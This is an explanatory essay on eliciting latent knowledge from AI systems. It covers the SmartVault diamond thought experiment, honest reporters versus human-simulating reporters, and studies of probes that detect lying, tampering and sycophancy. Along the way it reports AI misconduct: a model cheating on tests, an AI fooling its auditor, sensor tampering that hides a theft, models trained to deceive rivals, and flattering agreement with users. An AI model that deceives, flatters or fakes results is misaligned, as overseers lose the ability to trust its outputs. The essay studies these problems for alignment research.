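METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating because people could still read what the model had done. If a system's actions become too complicated to follow, its trainers have to judge it by results, which can be faked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with another diamond, kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery.

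The AI that runs the vault uses a network called the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record. People rate some of these videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence of actions whose video rates highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The video would then show what looks like a safe diamond and get a top rating.

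This is the webcam problem again, but now the world model is learned. AIXI-atomic's designers chose its world model and could read every entry in it, but the real universe didn't fit it. Training has adjusted the predictor's world model to real footage, so it fits the real world well, but nobody can read it. The predictor must keep track of the theft in some form, or it couldn't foresee that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the real one has gone, and the trainers want to extract that information.

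Christiano once blamed the diamond maximizer's difficulty on its hand-written definition. The vault has no such definition, but a version of the problem remains. He and his colleagues think a clean change of concepts, such as from atoms to quantum fields, is a useful picture but unlikely to be how the mismatch between a network's concepts and ours arises. They worry more about networks that reason partly in ways that match no human concept.

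### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers would reward correct answers in simple cases, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

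At least two kinds of reporter would get all the simple cases right. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's world model that correspond to the diamond. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is still in the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the list of actions.

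| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a badly placed photograph | A diamond with a paper edge | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect photograph | A diamond | No | Yes |

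The first three rows can appear in training with the right labels, but the fourth can't, because the labellers would be fooled too. If a few such cases got in with the wrong label, training would favour the simulator, in much the same way as with the mislabelled polite smiles. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because even then the two reporters do equally well in training.

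They also restrict themselves to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond has left the room, and exclude ones like whether a stone of carbon-14 is a diamond. Their problem therefore concerns what Wentworth called latent variables and leaves aside where the boundary of a concept should lie.

### Three repairs and how each could fail

Christiano and colleagues test methods through a game between two players. One proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other tries to describe a predictor for which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible case defeats the proposal. This standard is strict, and a method that fails it might still work on every network anyone builds.

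One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the video. The operator knows the camera was rigged, so a reporter that imitates the watchers would be wrong whenever they were fooled. For example, if the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find, the operator might use number 9 while the watchers happen to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing amiss.

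But a better imitator could check all 100. It would still reason only from the video and the actions, in terms people understand, and it would get all the operator's tricks right. It would fail when the vault's AI used a trick that depended on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Another proposal penalizes complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between that model and the predictor's. But the dictionary gets longer as the two models diverge. In a made-up example, a human model might take 10 million numbers to store, and the dictionary might take 1 million if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, 5 million if it uses molecules, and 20 million if it uses fields. The penalty would favour the honest translator in the first two cases and the human simulator in the third.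 Restricting the reporter to questions about diamonds would shorten the dictionary, but there is no limit on how long even that part could be.

A third proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor has to compute where the diamond goes before it can compute what the camera will show, so the trainers could penalize a reporter for relying on later steps. The human simulator needs the finished video, so it would receive the largest penalty.

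In the counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds that *either* the diamond will be there *or* people will think so can answer "yes" at once. It finishes earlier than the honest reporter, but its answer is wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

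The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the video stays the same. Two worlds can produce the same video, one with a diamond and one without. The human simulator would give the same answer for both, but the translator would distinguish them. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers at random.

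Christiano put the chance that any method could pass this test at perhaps 50%, and he and his colleagues were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022. Later researchers have mostly asked the more modest question of what happens in real networks.

### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program puts an object called Diamond in a list, then a "protector" and a "robber" run some code. Three sensors check the list for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the list's printed description. In one program, the protector rewrites the shininess and description sensors so that they always pass, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness.

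The researchers trained a small language model to predict the sensors' readings. They gave it 5,000 simple programs in which the sensors were always right and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three sensors passed even though there was no diamond. The task was to tell real diamonds from fakes in the harder programs without true labels for them.

Their most widely successful method used botched thefts, in which only some of the sensors are fooled. If the hardness sensor passes but the printed description doesn't mention a diamond, somebody has probably interfered. They trained a probe on the network's activity to recognise programs in which the sensors disagree, and then applied it to programs in which all of them pass. The method depends on some thefts being botched, because otherwise the probe has no examples to learn from.

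Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues call the remaining gap to a classifier trained on the true answers large in one passage and small in another. Results were worse on more realistic material. In stories where an AI has to meet a profit target and may fool its auditor instead, some methods that learned only from the simple cases tended to rank fakes above real successes. In a test of whether a program was correct or merely passed its test cases, which resembles METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, no method came close to closing the gap.

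### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether a probe trained where a model is truthful still works where it isn't. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the Bob version accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high.

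The experiment combines the two changes that matter in the vault, from truthful to untruthful and from easy to hard. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0.

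A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes would have scored 0.53 on the hard questions, and one trained on correct answers could reach 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of that gap. When the name changed but the questions were no harder, it recovered 89%. A separate method, which only flagged activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95.

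Probes on the middle layers of the networks did best. Those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking what the model was about to say. As Mallen and colleagues point out, training on Alice's questions doesn't determine whether a probe learns "the correct answer" or "the answer this model will give", because the model answers those questions correctly.

The results are some evidence that the probes don't just copy the model's own output. They are much weaker evidence against the human simulator, because the correct answers in these datasets are also what a careful person with a calculator or an atlas would say. A probe that tracked informed human opinion would have scored just as well.

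### Allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly the ambiguity in Alice's questions can mislead. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should give the true number if the user is an ally and the other number if the user is a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train some models to play this way and instructed others to do so.

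With allies, the true number always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite. A probe that tracks the truth will score near 1 as a truth detector on rivals, and one that tracks the called-for answer will score near 0.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on allies and rivals |
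|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward in larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with ordinary settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The third model had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, which explains the rate of about half.

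The last column shows that the number could still be read from the model, so the score of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Jayabahu cautions that the second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the secret outright, so the probe may have been reading a leftover copy of the prompt. When he made models work out the secret themselves, none deceived reliably enough to test.

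His remedy also requires training a probe on rivals, which takes cases where the model deceives and somebody knows the truth. The vault's owners have no such cases. They can stage and label their own thefts, but this is the proposal in which a person operates the vault, and it covers only the tricks that people can think of.

The same weakness appears with simpler material. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual sentences, and they were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked sentences containing "not" almost exactly backwards. The problem went away in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues had suggested choosing the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it ever will on its own training material, but following that rule would probably have meant using one of the bad layers.

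### Telling people what they believe

Probes can detect some kinds of deliberate lying well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier result with Llama 3.3 70B, in which a probe caught 87% of lies told in role-play and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well such probes generalize by training them on true and false statements of five kinds, including facts of nature, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on flattering lies. The model first answered a science question by itself, then a user who claimed a relevant doctorate gave a different answer, and they collected the cases in which the model switched to agree. On these the probes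 scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

This is the closest of these experiments to the human simulator, because the model's output matches what a particular person already thinks. A probe trained on all the kinds, including flattery, did well, so the information was present in the network. But as with Jayabahu's rivals, finding it required labelled examples of the failure.

Post-training seems to make this worse. A similar probe scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 after the model was trained as an assistant. Du and colleagues found that the representation of truth survived post-training almost intact, but they tested plain statements, without a user the model might try to please.

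### Looking for truth without labels

If nobody can label the hard cases, one could look for the truth without labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed searching a model's activity for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do "what the character in the prompt believes" and "what a conservative would agree with".

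Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on material with a distracting feature of this sort. One set consisted of political claims that fact-checkers had rated. Most methods sorted these claims by political leaning instead of accuracy, because political leaning was more prominent in the model. Training on an easy task with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, didn't reliably fix this, and neither did combining the two approaches.

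*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had already found a limit of this kind. It invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and its method did no better than chance at discovering the preference because the model had no way of knowing about it. The vault's owners would have much the same problem if "the diamond is really there" turned out to be a less prominent feature than "the diamond appears to be there".

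Newer methods go beyond simple probes. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both from the model's outputs alone and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to disclose what the first one knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests for knowledge that a model conceals, and reproduces its basic reading on eight models. On Gemma-3, one of the eight, rescaling the internal activity before reading it raised the recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735, so a concept can look absent because of a technical choice in the measurement.

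*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closest to a new answer to the vault. It trains a model under many grades of oversight, from poor to good, and tells it which grade applies. At deployment, the model has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. No training example has that grade, so the model must extrapolate. It might extrapolate to telling the truth, or to saying what would satisfy an extremely thorough human who checks all 100 software flaws but knows nothing about the transistors.

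### From reading to aiming

If one of these methods worked on the vault, its owners could ask about each plan and reject any that would lose the diamond, even if they didn't understand how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues hope that such a reporter could eventually help produce a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximize. They add that an AI trained on that reward might still behave well in training and badly afterwards, as the CoinRun agent did.

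Finding where a network represents the diamond is also a different task from making the network pursue it. Ying and colleagues found something similar for truth. When they pushed the model's activity along a direction that worked only for one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers of that kind. When they pushed it along the general direction, which tracks truth across all kinds, its performance got slightly worse. The general direction carries information that the model may not use when it answers.

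Designers could instead reward the AI according to the reader's output, or let it use that output to choose plans. The reader would then be a fixed scorer, open to the kind of search that found the tornado. Using the reader only to veto plans puts less pressure on it, but the vault would still search until it found a plan the reader didn't veto.

Further training can also make a probe less accurate. Jayabahu cites a study in which ordinary reward training, with no pressure to fool the probes, lowered their average score outside the material they were trained on to 0.376 across four models. He doesn't claim to know why. Whatever the cause, a designer who had tied a goal to a direction in the network would have to check after every round of training that the direction still tracked the diamond, and could do so only with cases where someone already knew where the diamond was.
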